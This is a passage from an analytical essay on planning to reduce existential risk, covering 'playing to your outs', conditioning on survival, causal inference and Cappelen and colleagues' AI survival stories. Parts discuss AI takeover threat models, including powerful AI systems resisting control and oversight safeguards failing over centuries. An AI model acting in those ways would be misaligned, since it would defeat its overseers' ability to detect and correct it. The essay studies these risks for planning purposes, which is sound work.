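Ladish thinks his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's, and that the difference is in how the wording makes people feel. He was very confident that the talk of dying hurt his own motivation, but not very confident that his phrase would suit people in general. Neither man offers evidence beyond personal experience on this point.

### Outs that nobody knows about

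Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought its card game analogy was misleading. Magic players know what is in their decks, but Joe Collman pointed out that people trying to prevent a catastrophe don't know all their outs and may be wrong about the ones they think they have. They may feel they are playing to their outs while ruining others they never noticed. Another commenter added that in a slightly more complicated game, one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears, in which case ordinary good play is usually better than a gamble. A third compared the most promising plans to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

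Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard and said he knew of none. He was working on things that outs might require and hoping someone would find one. His post had already said that playing to your outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them, for example by searching for new approaches to alignment or for policies that would give people more time. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people had identified outs and played to them. His answer is reasonable, but it loses much of the analogy's appeal, because a card player has the advantage of knowing which card to wait for.

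The same ignorance can make drastic plans look justified. Collman's example was buying time. Many people would count this as an out, and they could attempt it in many harmful ways. Some of these would look rational to someone who assumed there was no other way to avoid losing the future. People can make that assumption without stating it, just by forgetting to ask whether anyone else has, or will have, a better approach.

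Being fairly sure that no other way exists isn't enough, either. Suppose a planner is 90% sure of it, and that if the planner is right, a drastic plan would raise the chance of survival from 0% to 1%. In the remaining 10% of cases, another way exists that would give humanity a 50% chance, but the drastic plan would damage it and lower that chance to 30%. The plan gains 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 percentage points and loses 0.10 × 20 = 2, so it makes survival less likely overall. This happens even though the planner's assumption is probably true, because nearly all of humanity's chance of survival comes from the cases where it is false.

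Ladish answers in his post that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that he isn't giving anyone permission to carry out bad ones. In the comments he argued that the larger problem was that people weren't trying to make good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation. Collman replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawn to dangerous plans could outweigh many drawn to good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people inclined to rash, destructive plans tend to execute them badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This example is only slightly reassuring, because Aum still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas.

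A plan can be a real out and still not be worth carrying out. A Magic player can ignore everything except the chance of winning, because any win is better than any loss. One commenter noted that people outside the game have other things to lose. The advice to "play to your outs" is the same however small the improvement in the odds, but an expensive or drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, and perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%.

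Another commenter expected that a hundred people following the slogan without shared leadership would do many unconnected things, often working against each other. For instance, one group might rely on keeping the genomes of dangerous viruses secret, while another published them so that vaccine makers could prepare. Each plan could make sense on its own assumption but would damage the other. Ladish's distinction helps somewhat, because people working on different conditions that success really requires are at least contributing to the same outcome. But they would still have to agree on what those conditions are and how to divide the work.

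### When it is safe to assume the rest

Whether a planner may assume something unlikely depends less on its probability than on what happens without it. In January 2026 Forethought published a rule of thumb that makes part of this precise, based on an idea of Owen Cotton-Barratt's. The rule is that someone working on one of several factors that multiply should act as if they are optimistic about the others. Forethought derives it from the earlier product of survival and flourishing, measuring flourishing by the chance of a mostly great future. A project that improves survival most where a great future is likely can be more valuable than one that improves it most where a great future is unlikely, even if it raises the chance of survival less on average, because it saves humanity where there is more to gain.

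The rule also applies to conditions for survival itself. Suppose that surviving some terrible pandemic requires both A, that essential workers have respirators that stop the virus, and B, that a monitoring network detects the outbreak in time. B has a probability of 0.1. The donor can pay for a stockpile that only the network's warning would release, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of A where B holds and nothing elsewhere. Or they can pay for a general stockpile that adds 1 point to the chance of A everywhere. Since survival needs both conditions,

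gain in the chance of survival = P(B) × gain in the chance of A where B holds.

The linked stockpile is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and the general one 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The general stockpile raises the chance of A five times as much on average, by 1 point instead of 0.2, but most of that increase comes in cases where humanity is lost anyway. P(B) is the same in both calculations, so it can't affect which stockpile is better, and the donor may choose between them as if B were certain.

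They must not then believe that B is certain. The probability of B matters again when they compare either stockpile with something else, such as improving the network or preventing the pandemic. If A has a probability of 0.3 and is independent of B, adding one percentage point to the probability of B would be worth 0.003, which is more than either stockpile is worth.

The calculation also depends on B being necessary. Suppose humanity still has a 20% chance of surviving if workers have respirators but the network fails. The general stockpile then also helps in the nine-tenths of cases where the network fails, adding 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018 to the chance of survival.

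| | Stockpile linked to the network | General stockpile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in the chance of A where B holds | 2 points | 1 point |
| Gain in the chance of A where B fails | 0 points | 1 point |
| Average gain in the chance of A | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Gain in survival if B is necessary | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Gain in survival if A without B gives a 20% chance | 0.002 | 0.0028 |

The general stockpile is the better choice if the chance of surviving with A but without B is above about 11%. Collman's objection is strongest here. A planner may call B necessary simply because they can't think of a way to survive without it, but to reject the general stockpile they would need to be confident that no such way has even an 11% chance of working.

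Stated more exactly, Ladish's distinction is that it is safe to assume B when nearly all the chance of survival lies in worlds where B holds, even if those worlds are rare. Four independent conditions with a 20% chance each have only a 0.16% chance of all holding, whether they are necessary for survival or merely convenient for the plan. If all four are necessary, assuming them excludes only worlds in which humanity would die anyway, but if they are merely convenient, it may exclude most of the worlds in which humanity could survive.

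### When A and B go together

Necessary conditions often share causes. For instance, governments that run a good monitoring network have probably already bought respirators. A donor who assumes that B holds should also assume that governments are competent, and ask what their countries would still lack.

Suppose the chance of A is still 0.3 overall but 0.95 where B holds. The chance of survival is then 0.095, about three times the 0.03 it would be if A and B were independent. But where B holds, respirators can add at most 5 percentage points to the chance of A, so even a perfect stockpile could raise the chance of survival by only 0.005, compared with 0.07 under independence. If the stockpile now added half a point where B holds instead of two, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.0005, and the donor would probably do better to work on the network.

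The correlation could also be negative. If governments trusted the network so much that they bought fewer respirators, A would be less likely where B holds. Survival would be less likely too, but there would be a larger gap for the donor's stockpile to fill.

Forethought expects survival and flourishing to be positively correlated, since a more competent civilisation is more likely to achieve both. Someone working on survival who follows the rule should therefore picture a fairly competent world, where others are already doing some of the obvious work. A project meant to make up for incompetent governments may look excellent on average but help mostly in worlds where the future would go badly even if humanity survived.

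## Starting from survival and asking how it came about

Before assuming that some condition holds, a planner has to know whether survival really depends on it. Conditioning on survival, or supposing that humanity survived and asking why, is one way to find out. The donor who worries about engineered pandemics could do it like this:

1. Define survival. The donor might say that humanity survives if no pandemic has caused an existential catastrophe by 2100.
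2. List the ways it could come about. Perhaps nobody ever built a dangerous enough virus. Perhaps somebody did, but a monitoring network caught the outbreak early, or good masks stopped it spreading.
3. Weight each of these by how probable it is given survival.
4. Look for features that are more common in the surviving worlds than in all worlds together.
5. Turn those features into candidate interventions. If surviving worlds have monitoring networks unusually often, the donor considers paying for one.

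The donor can reason this way without believing that humanity will survive. They keep their earlier probability of survival, and study the worlds where humanity survives only to see where that probability comes from.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. If S stands for survival and W for a kind of world,

P(W given S) = P(W) × P(S given W) / P(S).

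In the running example, the default chance of survival is 0.90 in an easy world and 0.41 overall. Conditioning on survival therefore multiplies the probability of an easy world by 0.90/0.41, or about 2.2. It barely changes the probability of a middling world and divides the probability of a hard world by about eight.

| Kind of world | Probability | Probability given survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
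| Easy | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A donor who fixed the most likely scenario would plan for a hard world, but only about one in twenty surviving worlds is hard. Two-thirds of surviving worlds are easy, but the donor's help is least needed there, so these percentages aren't yet enough to decide how to divide the budget.

For the fourth step, suppose that a good monitoring network exists in 60% of easy worlds, 40% of middling ones and 20% of hard ones, and that within each kind of world humanity survives equally often with or without one. Networks then exist in 38% of all worlds but 52% of surviving worlds. In general, a feature is more common in surviving worlds exactly when survival is likelier with it than without it. The network is therefore only a candidate, because in this example it is correlated with survival but doesn't cause it.

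### Older ways of reasoning backwards

Planners worked backwards from a chosen goal long before anyone applied the idea to extinction. John Robinson named one such method in *Energy Backcasting* (1982). Energy planners usually forecast demand and then looked for ways to supply it. Robinson proposed that they describe a future energy system they wanted, then work backwards to see whether it was feasible and which policies would lead to it.

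Backcasting suits a goal that people can describe in some detail, such as a country that runs on renewable power. Survival is much vaguer, because many different futures count as survival. A backcaster also chooses a goal because it is desirable, and may study a route to it without asking how likely that route is. Someone who conditions on survival has to weight the routes by probability, which is harder but gives some protection against favoring a route just because it is appealing.

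Some evidence suggests that supposing an outcome has happened changes how people explain it. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to give reasons for events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People who took the outcome as certain wrote longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons described specific happenings. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself.

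The experimenters in this study counted and classified reasons but did not test whether the reasons were correct. Many management guides cite the study for a stronger claim. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The study's result suggests only that a donor who imagines survival as a fact will produce a longer and more concrete list in step 2. It gives no reason to trust the probabilities in step 3, and concrete stories tend to seem more likely than they are.

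### Four ways to survive AI

The fullest attempt to list the routes to survival, by Cappelen and colleagues, is about AI and considers the next few thousand years. Its definition of failure includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. By this definition, humanity would still have survived if AI systems held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

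If humanity survives, either AI never became extremely powerful or it did so without destroying humanity, and they see two main ways each could happen.

In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard for anyone ever to build an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because AI systems could help to improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Millions of human-level systems might also be enough to threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Some sceptics reply that today's methods will never produce good planning, or will run out of human writing to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such limits may matter for decades but probably not for millennia.

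In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last thousands of years, even though many people don't believe in the danger, the systems are profitable, and anyone who stops alone falls behind. The paper describes three ways to overcome these obstacles. People might be persuaded by argument, as they eventually were about slavery, AI systems might talk them into a ban, or accidents might frighten them into one. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore, and one big enough to force a ban is much less likely. Airships never recovered from the Hindenburg disaster, but hardly anyone proposes banning cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

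*Alignment* is the story in which extremely powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. The systems don't have to be benevolent. One that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would be enough. But even that system would need electricity and materials that people also want, and it might resist being controlled. Competition between developers also makes indifference unstable, because if one system left for space without harming anyone, the laboratories would go back to work on a more useful one.

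In *oversight*, some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them. The main obstacle is time, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. If the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI could help make AI safer, but expect dangerous periods whenever new abilities get ahead of the safeguards. They also expect developers to respond to any gain in safety by building more powerful systems.

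Several of these obstacles are much more serious over thousands of years than over one century. If a donor defines survival as reaching 2100, a ban only has to last decades, so the donor should give cultural plateaus, and perhaps technical ones, more weight than the paper does.

### From the stories to a probability

To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next. The chance of destruction is the chance that every coin lands tails:

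P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

Because each probability is conditional on the earlier layers failing, nobody has to decide which story to count when two would have worked. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Estimates of 5% to 25% for every layer give a range of roughly 32% to 81% (the paper gives 24% for the lower end, which doesn't match its formula).

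The same figures also show how the surviving worlds divide among the layers, which is what a planner wants to know. The table below has one column for each of three imaginary forecasters from the paper. Each cell gives the layer's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, then its share of the surviving worlds, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Survival story | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
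| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | 0.50 (53%) | 0.10 (13%) | 0.05 (10%) |
| Cultural plateau | 0.50 (27%) | 0.20 (23%) | 0.30 (55%) |
| Alignment | 0.50 (13%) | 0.50 (46%) | 0.20 (26%) |
| Oversight | 0.50 (7%) | 0.40 (18%) | 0.10 (10%) |
| Chance of destruction | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The moderate optimist has equal confidence in every layer, but more than half of their surviving worlds have a technical plateau, only because that layer comes first. In those worlds, nobody finds out whether alignment would have worked. This doesn't mean that alignment matters only a quarter as much as a plateau.

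Cappelen and colleagues think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Even someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them has to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below that. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure humanity will be fine but has never said how. But all the inputs are guesses, and reasonable-looking guesses give anything from a small risk to a large one.

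### What each story recommends

Different work is useful under each story. If the science is going to stall anyway, people should concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation. Oversight calls for better tools to detect and disable dangerous systems. Alignment calls for technical research but also, according to Cappelen and colleagues, for treating AI systems well and perhaps giving them rights, so that the systems have less reason to fight. They also suggest investing in the space industry to reduce competition for resources on Earth.

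The cultural plateau is the awkward case. The paper imagines an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so nobody is alarmed or bans anything, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Preventing the first accident removed what might have been the best chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into a lasting ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

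Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposed that unrest over jobs lost to automation might prompt a ban, just as an accident might. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such unrest has usually delayed technology without stopping it, as the Luddites found. One exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of worries about automation. But angry workers in America have little influence on policy in China, so a worldwide ban would require more than such unrest.

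### Stories missing from the list

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be other ways to survive. For instance, many powerful AI systems with different goals might keep one another in check, so that none could destroy humanity even if that were its goal. The original paper classifies this as oversight, but people in such a world might not be overseeing anything. Adding "any other way of surviving" to the list wouldn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it.

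Leaving out ways to survive makes destruction look too likely, so Dung treats the result as an upper limit. The more usual method lists ways that AI could destroy humanity. Leaving some of those out makes destruction look too unlikely, so this method gives a lower limit. He recommends using both. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept a balance between AI systems as a fifth story and agree that their figure is in principle an upper limit, but they doubt that it is far too high. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you will probably have covered the real one. The comparison seems too generous to their list of stories, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties, while humanity has no experience of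 surviving extremely powerful AI.

A missing story can also matter much more to a planner than to a forecaster. Suppose a pessimist gives each of the four layers a 1% chance, which makes the chance of destruction about 96%, but overlooks a fifth story that has a 2% chance if the others fail. Including the fifth story lowers the chance of destruction by only two percentage points, so the pessimist's forecast was almost right. But that story accounts for a third of the surviving worlds, so a plan that leaves it out misses one of the main ways humanity could survive.

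Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the layered model can make destruction look too unlikely. He argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should give destruction a higher probability than they might at first, because of how the layers are related. The formula is easy to fill in carelessly. Governments that failed to agree on a ban will probably be worse at oversight, so a person who gives oversight a 50% chance in general should give it less once the ban has failed. If the last three layers each had a 30% chance of working after earlier failures, instead of 50%, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would become about 17%.

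### A market in explanations

Yudkowsky put a similar question to the public on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. His market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, asks what the reason will be. The price of each answer is a rough measure of how probable traders think that reason is, supposing that things do turn out okay. When 559 people had traded, at some point after 2 July 2025, these were the main answers:

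| Reason | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Something simple just works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being kind | 17% |
| Alignment with roughly today's methods is easier than Yudkowsky expects, and the leading group manages it in time | 15% |
| People get AI to do the alignment research for them | 13% |
| A new kind of AI overtakes deep learning and is much easier to align | 9% |
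| Progress is gradual enough for earlier discoveries to make each new step safe | 8% |
| Something wonderful that isn't on the list | 8% |
| The world agrees to prevent powerful AGI until people have found a safer way forward, such as enhancing human intelligence | 7% |

In all of the top three answers, which together had 45%, aligning AI turned out to be manageable. The balance between competing AI systems that Dung thought important had 1.3%. By the time 593 people had traded on Manifold, gradual progress was at 18% and "something wonderful" at 16%, about double their earlier figures, while the second answer in the table had dropped to 9%. The 16% means traders thought there was about a one-in-six chance that the real reason was missing from Yudkowsky's list.

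Yudkowsky himself warned that people give an outcome more probability when someone splits it into many separate stories, and that his ability to invent 15 happy endings doesn't make a happy ending more likely. The prices can't show how likely an okay outcome is, because they are all conditional on one. But splitting can still distort the comparison between answers, since a reason listed in three versions gets three chances to attract bets. The answers also overlap. If AI helped governments cooperate, and they then delayed AGI long enough to solve alignment, several answers would be partly right.

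One reader thought the list neglected the possibility that AGI would be disappointing, no more important than the internet. Another wanted an answer in which tests of early systems showed vividly how they would destroy humanity, and frightened world leaders into stopping. A third sorted the answers by what they required of people and found that, at the market prices of the time, about 74% of the probability outside the catch-all was on answers that depended mostly on luck and didn't require anyone to do anything especially competent. The market's favourites are therefore a poor list of things to fund, even if traders have judged their probabilities correctly.

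The definition of "okay" was also controversial. To count as okay, the future has to achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible outcome, and people alive now mustn't die or suffer some other awful fate. One reader objected that this would count a human civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies as a failure if it fell short of 20%. A defender of the threshold admitted it was arbitrary and personal.

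*AI Survival Stories* uses a very different test. It counts humanity as surviving even if AI takes over the Earth and leaves people to live in something like a wildlife refuge, an outcome that would almost certainly fail Yudkowsky's test. When the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised a related possibility, that people survive for a very long time at a very low standard of living, Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their definition left it out. A donor who uses probabilities from either source first needs to check that its definition of success matches their own.

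The prices deserve only modest trust. Traders risk no real money and may wait decades for a result, and someone will then have to judge which reason was correct. In another version of the market, where traders could write their own answers, the leading answers included "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%, which was apparently an advertisement for one of the traders.

### When survival is unlikely

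The surviving worlds in the running example are mostly familiar ones, because the donor thinks humanity has a fairly good chance of surviving. If survival were less likely, more of them could be unusual. Suppose there is a 2% chance of some great upheaval, such as a war that ends most scientific research, and that humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving in that case. If the chance of survival without the upheaval is 41%, only about 2% of the surviving worlds involve it. If that chance is 0.5%, about two-thirds of them do, because the upheaval is as likely as before but humanity now rarely survives without it.

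*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)* describes three problems that follow from this. The essay is a reply to MacAskill's case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. It concludes that pessimists shouldn't focus on this, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. But some of its points also apply to people trying to make survival more likely.

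One problem is that strange worlds are hard to reason about. If scientists learned to copy human minds into computers by 2030, for example, earlier economic trends would be a poor guide to what came next. Supposing survival can also shift moral beliefs. In the essay's example, it lowers the probability that animals matter as much as humans from 59% to 34%. Simpler numbers show how. Say there is a 40% chance that humans are special, and humanity is four times as likely to survive if they are. Say also that the chance that animals matter equally is 10% if humans are special and 90% if they aren't. Supposing survival then raises the chance that humans are special to 73%, and lowers the chance that animals matter equally from 58% to 32%.

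Someone working on survival needs to understand the worlds where humanity survives only up to the point where it is safe, which is easier than predicting how well things go for centuries afterwards. The change in moral beliefs hardly affects them, unless it changes how much they value survival. But they still face the rest of the problem, because they are looking for causes in worlds where their usual knowledge may not apply.

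Humanity could survive against the odds in a world that is otherwise ordinary. In the essay's example, survival depends entirely on the random numbers with which one AI system begins its training, and 1% of the possible starting points are good. The surviving worlds are then ordinary except for one lucky draw. According to the essay, worlds that are strange all over will probably outnumber those with a single piece of luck, on most views. Someone working on survival would find the lucky draw disappointing anyway, since it gives them nothing obvious to promote.

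The surviving worlds may also differ more from one another. The essay illustrates this by representing possible worlds as points on a plane, with the most probable ones clustered around the centre. "Attractors" are scattered across the plane, some marked extinction and others survival, and each world has the outcome of its nearest attractor. If extinction covers most of the probable area, the surviving worlds lie in separate regions, which may be far apart.

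Whether surviving worlds really are more varied depends on how much the ways of surviving differ from one another. Suppose worlds differ only in how competent governments are, and that competence follows a bell curve. If humanity survives only when governments are more than two standard deviations from average in either direction, the chance of survival is about 4.6%, and the surviving worlds are 2.4 times as spread out as worlds in general. If it survives only when governments are more than two standard deviations above average, the chance is about 2.3%, and the surviving worlds are only a third as spread out, because they are all unusual in the same way. So a pessimist should expect variety only if they can think of several quite different ways to survive.

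In the essay's example, humanity might survive because governments were unexpectedly sensible and acted on early warnings, or because they were unexpectedly foolish and stopped AI development by starting a nuclear war over something trivial. Giving governments more power over AI companies would probably improve the future if governments are sensible and make it worse if they are foolish. A donor who can't tell which is more likely doesn't know whether to support or oppose the policy, and people who disagree about the probabilities will disagree about the policy too.

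Work on survival can run into the same difficulty. Preventing an AI accident helps in worlds where humanity survives through good oversight, but may do harm in worlds where the accident would have provoked a ban that saved humanity. The donor's respirators are safer because they are unlikely to make things worse in any world where humanity survives, though in many they will make no difference.

Finally, an upheaval may undo whatever the planner achieved before it. If today's policies are likely to lead to extinction, then humanity probably survived because something disrupted them, and that disruption may also have overturned a carefully negotiated law on sharing the benefits of AI. The essay's author promised a sequel on possible ways around these problems, but found none of the strategies they had in mind attractive.

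This last problem is less serious for someone trying to bring about survival, because their work may have served its purpose before the upheaval, or may even help cause the change that saves humanity. The risk is greatest for work that has to last through the upheaval and be useful afterwards. A monitoring network that depends on stable governments and regular air travel would be little use to people who survived the collapse of both, whereas respirators stored in many towns might still work.

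## Checking that a feature of surviving worlds would cause survival

Some features that are unusually common in surviving worlds helped humanity survive. Others, like the monitoring network in the earlier example, tend to appear where humanity would have survived anyway. For a feature F and survival S, neither P(F given S) nor P(S given F) is enough to tell them apart. Before spending any money, the donor also needs to estimate how likely survival would be if someone brought F about.

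The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, P(S given do(F)). Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that do(F) means cutting F off from its usual causes and forcing it to happen, while the rest of the world works as before. Someone who learns that F happened can infer which of its usual causes probably led to it, unless they forced it to happen themselves.

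### A treaty that changes nothing

Imagine that 30% of civilisations are competent, meaning good at noticing dangers and dealing with them. A treaty on dangerous research exists in 60% of competent civilisations and 10% of the others. Competent civilisations survive 70% of the time and the others 20%, and the treaty itself has no effect. Out of 1,000 civilisations, the expected numbers are:

| Civilisations | With a treaty | Survivors among these | Without a treaty | Survivors among these |
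| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent (300) | 180 | 126 | 120 | 84 |
| Other (700) | 70 | 14 | 630 | 126 |
| All (1,000) | 250 | 140 | 750 | 210 |

The treaty exists in 140 of the 350 surviving civilisations, or 40%, compared with 25% of all civilisations. Yet it makes no difference to survival, because competent civilisations survive 70% of the time with or without a treaty, and the others 20%. A donor who saw only the bottom row might think that a treaty doubles humanity's chances, since survival is 56% likely with a treaty and 28% likely without one.

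The correlation arises because competence causes both treaties and survival. Of the civilisations with a treaty, 72% are competent, so

P(S given treaty) = 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.56.

Imposing a treaty on every civilisation would leave only 30% of them competent, so

P(S given do(treaty)) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35,

which is exactly the chance of survival if nobody imposes anything. The gap can be even wider. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for the extreme case, where a common cause with probability p completely determines both the feature and the outcome. The outcome is then certain wherever the feature occurs naturally, but has only probability p if someone imposes the feature.

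The donor can still learn from the useless treaty, because it led them to identify competence as a cause of survival. Raising the share of competent civilisations by one percentage point would raise the chance of survival by half a percentage point, and treaties would become slightly more common as a side effect.

### Signing a treaty and obeying it

With real treaties, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nobody can see which row of the table a country belongs in. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three hypothetical types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly. The second wanted them but joined under pressure, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions held it back. The third has new leaders who regret that their predecessors joined but find leaving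 too risky. The treaty restrains only the last two, but countries that want weapons have good reason to hide that, so all three look alike in the data.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. According to CSIS, they estimated that a non-member has a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member has a 1.14% chance. A hidden difference between the two groups could explain part of this gap, though their checks suggest it would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

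Similar work on a monetary agreement reached the opposite conclusion. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, and found that the commitment itself seemed to have little effect on what governments did. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes the statistics and argues that a treaty can both attract well-behaved countries and restrain them. This is surely possible, so a donor who discovers a common cause hasn't yet shown that the treaty is useless.

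The broader record of treaties is a reason for caution. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Enforcement is a plausible way for a treaty to change behaviour, although countries that accept it may already be more willing to comply.

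### Causes that look like rivals

Studying only surviving worlds can also create a correlation between unrelated features. Suppose humanity survives a pandemic if it has either a good monitoring network or good masks, and dies out if it has neither. Each has an independent probability of 0.2. The probability of survival is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the probability of masks given survival is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. But among surviving worlds with a network, only 20% also have masks, while all surviving worlds without a network have them.

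Across all worlds, masks are just as likely with a network as without one. But a donor looking only at these worlds might conclude that networks drive out masks, perhaps because governments that buy one feel no need for the other. The two seem like rivals only because the donor has left out the 64% of worlds that had neither and died out. A network adds nothing where masks would have saved humanity anyway, but raising the probability of a network by 10 percentage points would still raise the chance of survival by 8 points.

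Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, the philosopher Stern describes a real case. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers didn't. If the mother didn't smoke, something else made the baby small, and the other causes are often more dangerous, so the difference doesn't mean that smoking protects babies. Comparing only babies of low weight, or only civilisations that survived, produces a false correlation, whereas comparing civilisations of equal competence in the treaty example removed one.

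### Asking what would happen if someone imposed it

The donor can start checking a feature by drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the treaty, arrows run from competence to the treaty and to survival, and the donor has to decide whether to draw another from the treaty to survival. To justify that arrow, the donor should be able to name a mechanism specific enough that someone could look for it. "Inspectors visit laboratories, and governments close those that break the rules" is specific enough, while "treaties promote cooperation" is too vague.

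The graph should also include time. Survival until 2100 can't cause a treaty signed in 2040, but a civilisation has to survive until 2090 to sign one in 2090. Features that take a long time to develop will therefore be more common among survivors even if they don't help them survive. A fairer comparison would include only civilisations that had survived until 2090.

It also matters whether the feature would still help if someone imposed it on a world that would not have produced it. The treaty might help only where governments are competent enough to enforce it, so that competent civilisations survive 80% of the time with a treaty and 60% without one, while the others survive 20% of the time either way. Survival is then about 63% likely with a treaty and 26% without one, a gap of 37 percentage points. But only 16% of the civilisations without a treaty are competent, so imposing one on every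 civilisation that lacks it would raise their average chance of survival by just 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. And a treaty that a government signs only because of a foreign donor's campaign may be weaker than one it wanted.

Prediction markets have the same problem. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market that put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Traders may have expected the no-fly zone to start a wider war. But they may also have thought that declaring one would show that leaders were aggressive and likely to do other dangerous things. Dynomight suggests making a small fraction of such decisions at random, so that common causes can't influence them, but doesn't want NATO to do this.

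The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, thinks organisers can usually design them to avoid the bias. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces it to information that arrives after traders set a price but before anyone decides. He would let insiders trade, and he would have decision-makers announce the timing of a decision just before making it. This could work for a choice the donor is about to make, but it would help much less with a treaty that governments might sign in 20 years, because by then they will know a great deal that today's traders don't.

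### When the donor's choice is itself evidence

Donors belong to the civilisation they are trying to save, so their choices may be a sign of its competence. Suppose donors like this one campaign for the useless treaty in 60% of competent civilisations and 10% of the others, and otherwise buy respirators. The respirators raise the chance of survival by one percentage point in either kind of civilisation. Philosophers disagree about what the donor should do.

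Followers of evidential decision theory choose the action with the highest expected value given that they take it. Followers of causal decision theory choose the action that would have the highest expected value if someone intervened to set it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the first expected value as E(U | A = a) and the second as E(U(a)), where U is how good the outcome is and A is the action.

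| Choice | Chance of survival given the choice | Chance of survival if someone imposed the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign for the treaty | 56% | 35% |
| Buy respirators | 29% | 36% |

An evidential decision theorist would therefore campaign, and a causal decision theorist would buy respirators.

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Earlier, someone good at predicting such choices put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more. *When to Take One Box, When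 to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reports that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

The case for evidential decision theory starts with how natural its rule sounds. David Papineau, quoted in Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, thinks the rule needs no further justification, since everyone wants it to be probable that they will get what they want. Its followers can also point out that people who take one box usually leave richer, and that civilisations whose donors campaign for the treaty survive about twice as often as those whose donors don't. If donors should prefer to find themselves in a civilisation whose donors campaign, it seems odd to advise them not to campaign.

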